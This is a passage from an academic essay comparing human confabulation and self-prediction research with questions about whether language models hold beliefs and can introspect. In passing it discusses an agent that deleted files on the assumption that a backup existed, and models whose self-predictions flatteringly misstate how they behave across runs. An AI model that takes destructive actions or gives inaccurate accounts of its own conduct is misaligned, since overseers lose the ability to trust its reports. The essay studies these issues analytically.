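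In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. The word pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason and said things like "My mother uses Tide" instead. When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. For some answers, though, the number who reported an influence was more than twice the number the pairs could have influenced.

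The closest human equivalent to counterfactual self-prediction is an experiment that used a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. The researchers gave 152 students the scene with or without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the students' ratings of the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the scene without the passage then saw the passage and made the same mistake, predicting that it would have increased the impact for them too.

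Nisbett and Wilson explain such answers as judgements of plausibility. A graphic description seems likely to upset a reader, and a position on a table doesn't seem like a reason to prefer a stocking. If so, outsiders should give the same answers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file and rate her in four ways. Different versions of the file included or left out five details, such as that she was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview. The participants then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who hadn't read the file guessed the effects from one-line descriptions.

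| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with true effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The participants knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated with the true effects at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Researchers now apply the same standard to language models when they compare a model with outside predictors.

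The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Each correlation is calculated from only five details, so a measured correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Each participant also read only one version of the file, so nobody could measure how the coffee detail affected any one person. Studies of language models don't have this problem, because an experimenter can run a model on both versions. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that participants did have some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would matter turned out to be no better than the participants'.

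Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) remark in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article may be the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme had continued it. They had begun one with a 2005 experiment on what they call choice blindness. 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. Three times, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected face and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed about 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than about 26% when the researchers included suspicions reported later. When they missed a switch, they usually defended a choice they hadn't made, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. Claude models made a similar mistake in Lindsey's experiments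 when they explained why they had meant to say a word that he had planted.

People also mispredict what they will do, often in a flattering direction. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students before a charity flower sale whether they would buy at least one daffodil. 83% said they would, and on average they expected 56% of their fellow students to buy one. After the sale, 43% reported buying one. The students' estimates for others were much more accurate than their predictions about themselves, so they seem to have known roughly how generous students are but ignored this when predicting their own behavior.

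The students who bought nothing still believed that the sale was for charity and that daffodils cost money. The people who chose stockings believed that one pair was better, although they didn't know what had caused that belief. Since people with ordinary beliefs often fail to explain and predict themselves, a failed self-prediction is weak evidence that a model has no belief. We already know that people have beliefs, but whether models do is the question at issue. That is a reason to look for other evidence about models, but it doesn't make their failed self-predictions more informative.

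### Whether a believer could be blind to its beliefs

Failure at self-prediction carries more weight if Sydney Shoemaker's theory is right. He calls a person self-blind if she is rational and understands what beliefs are, but can learn about her own only the way she learns about other people's. He argues that nobody could be self-blind. A rational person would see that it is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it", so she would learn to say "I believe it's raining" whenever she was prepared to say it was raining. She would then talk and act exactly like someone who knows her own beliefs, and there would be no reason to deny that she does.

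Byrne agrees that no such people exist. He thinks the obvious explanation is that self-knowledge requires only rationality and the other abilities people use to learn about the world.

If Shoemaker is right, a model that couldn't report its own beliefs at all would not be a rational believer. But his argument is about what someone believes now, so it doesn't imply that a believer can predict how often she would delete files after reading a different log. Current models also pass the easy part of his test, but this is weak evidence that they have beliefs, because a system trained on human text will learn to put "I believe" in front of the sentences it is prepared to assert, whether or not it has beliefs.

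Changing one's mind doesn't seem to require self-knowledge either. André Gallois imagines a self-blind creationist who becomes convinced of evolution. Gallois argues that because the man never knew he was a creationist, he can't remember having believed that life began in 4004 BC. Instead, he will seem to remember that, as of yesterday, life had begun in 4004 BC, which contradicts his new view. Byrne replies that the man will lose the old belief and gain the new one, as an animal with no concept of belief can do when it meets new evidence. The behavioural criterion requires only this kind of change, which the backup agent can make when it reads that the backup failed.

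### Deciding and predicting

Predicting one's own choice raises a further difficulty, because the predictor might answer by deciding what to do. Richard Moran argues that people know their own beliefs mainly by making up their minds. People often answer questions about their future actions the same way. Someone asked whether she is going to a party may think about whether to go, decide to, and say that she is.

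Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that people can't usefully predict their own choice while they are still deliberating about it. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she orders red. She can make sure she wins, so she should be willing to pay up to $100 for the bet. If the price she would pay measures her degree of belief, she must be certain that she will order red. White wine is then no longer a real possibility for her, and a theory of rational choice has nothing left to apply to. Levi thinks she could assign probabilities to her own options while deliberating without contradicting herself, but that they couldn't help her evaluate those options, which is what probabilities are for.

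Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects inferring people's beliefs from their bets. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it. The bet interferes with the belief it is supposed to measure, and the same happens when people bet on their own choices. He adds that a diner who is certain she won't order white wine is still able to order it. She also has better evidence about her choice than any onlooker, including slight inclinations that nobody else can detect, so it would be odd if onlookers could assign probabilities to it and she couldn't. Some theories treat deliberation as revising these probabilities until they stop changing.

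Hájek's objection to the betting argument is convincing, but an experimenter doesn't have to take sides, because the test puts the prediction and the choice in separate contexts. Levi agrees that people may assign probabilities to their own actions when they aren't deliberating about them. The nearest case in the debate is Hájek's example of a person who expects his twin, facing the same decision, to choose as he does. A model reasons in the same way when it works out what it would do and assumes that another instance would do the same. This reasoning is reliable only to the extent that instances resemble each other, and Smolin and Wilder found that separate runs of one model can reach quite different conclusions.

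When a person says that she will go to the party, she may be forming an intention that later helps get her there. A model's answer can't influence its choice in this way when the two happen in separate contexts, because the instance that makes the choice never sees the answer. The answer can still sound like a decision. Byrne borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe in which a student says "I am going to fail this exam". The student may be estimating his chances or announcing that he intends to fail. Similarly, "I would keep the files" can be an estimate of how often the model would keep them or a statement of what it thinks it should do.

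If a self-prediction is a statement of policy and the runs contradict it, the model has failed to follow its policy rather than misjudged its own behaviour. Some of the flattering bias in models' self-predictions may come from this. An experimenter can reduce the ambiguity by asking "In how many of 30 runs would you delete the files?" instead of "What would you do?" The fourth agent in the table might still state its good intention when asked what it would do, but give a figure closer to 95% when asked about the 30 runs.

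### Whether language models introspect at all

Some researchers think a model's statements about itself might come from introspection, while others think "introspection" is the wrong word for anything current models do. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to illustrate the issue. A person can know she is hungry without observing her own behaviour, but everyone else has to infer it from what she says and does.

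Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan defend a "lightweight" notion of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). Roughly, they count an accurate report about an internal state as introspective if the state causes the report. Their main example is the temperature setting, which controls randomness. A model wrote a short text and then estimated whether its temperature was high or low. It correctly identified a low setting from its text, and a high setting when prompted to write more text first, though its accuracy varied. The temperature affects the text, which in turn affects the estimate, so the internal setting is an indirect cause of the report.

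Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects that this path runs through public evidence. Someone who rereads a paragraph she wrote about elephants may conclude from its muddled sentences that she was anxious when she wrote it. She could draw the same conclusion about a stranger from the stranger's paragraph, so she isn't introspecting. The lightweight account builds on work by François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, who also don't count it as introspection when a scientist learns about her own mind by applying a theory to her behaviour. By that standard, the temperature estimate isn't introspection.

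Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own text better than another model's. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* made this comparison and found no such advantage. That result is strong evidence against the temperature example, though not against every claim that models introspect.

The same paper proposes a stricter definition. A process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is needed because an outsider with unlimited resources could study every number in the network. But whether a process meets the definition depends heavily on who the third party is. An experimenter who can run the model can get its answer to a short question with about as much computation as asking for a prediction would take, and more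 reliably. A model that predicts its answer by simulating it therefore has no advantage over that experimenter, though it may have one over another model that can't run it.

Zakharova also argues that introspection needs a subject that persists through time, and that a chat history the model rereads at every step is too little to provide one. Another of her objections is that genuine introspection leaves no room for error about whose state it is. A hungry person can't sensibly wonder "Someone is hungry, but is it me?", whereas a model reading erratic text can be wrong about whose sampling temperature was high. Finally, she points out that a heating system that monitors the temperature in every room and reports to its owner also tracks its own states, and nobody calls that introspection.

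The claim that introspection needs a persisting subject is the most doubtful of these. Zakharova accepts that some readers will think a subject that existed only for a moment could introspect. Her point about mistaken identity is stronger, but it applies best to reports that models base on text. In Lindsey's injection experiments the text stayed the same, so a model that detected a change couldn't have been reading someone else's output. It is still unclear whether the model represented the change as its own. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that parts of a model that detect such anomalies also help it report signals that arise without interference, but leaves open whether models have privileged access without fine-tuning.

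None of these positions on introspection settles whether models have beliefs. Zakharova allows that language models may have rich internal representations, perhaps functionally similar to mental states, and still be unable to introspect. If she is right about introspection, the backup agent can't introspect to find out why it deleted the files, but it might still have deleted them because it assumed a backup existed.
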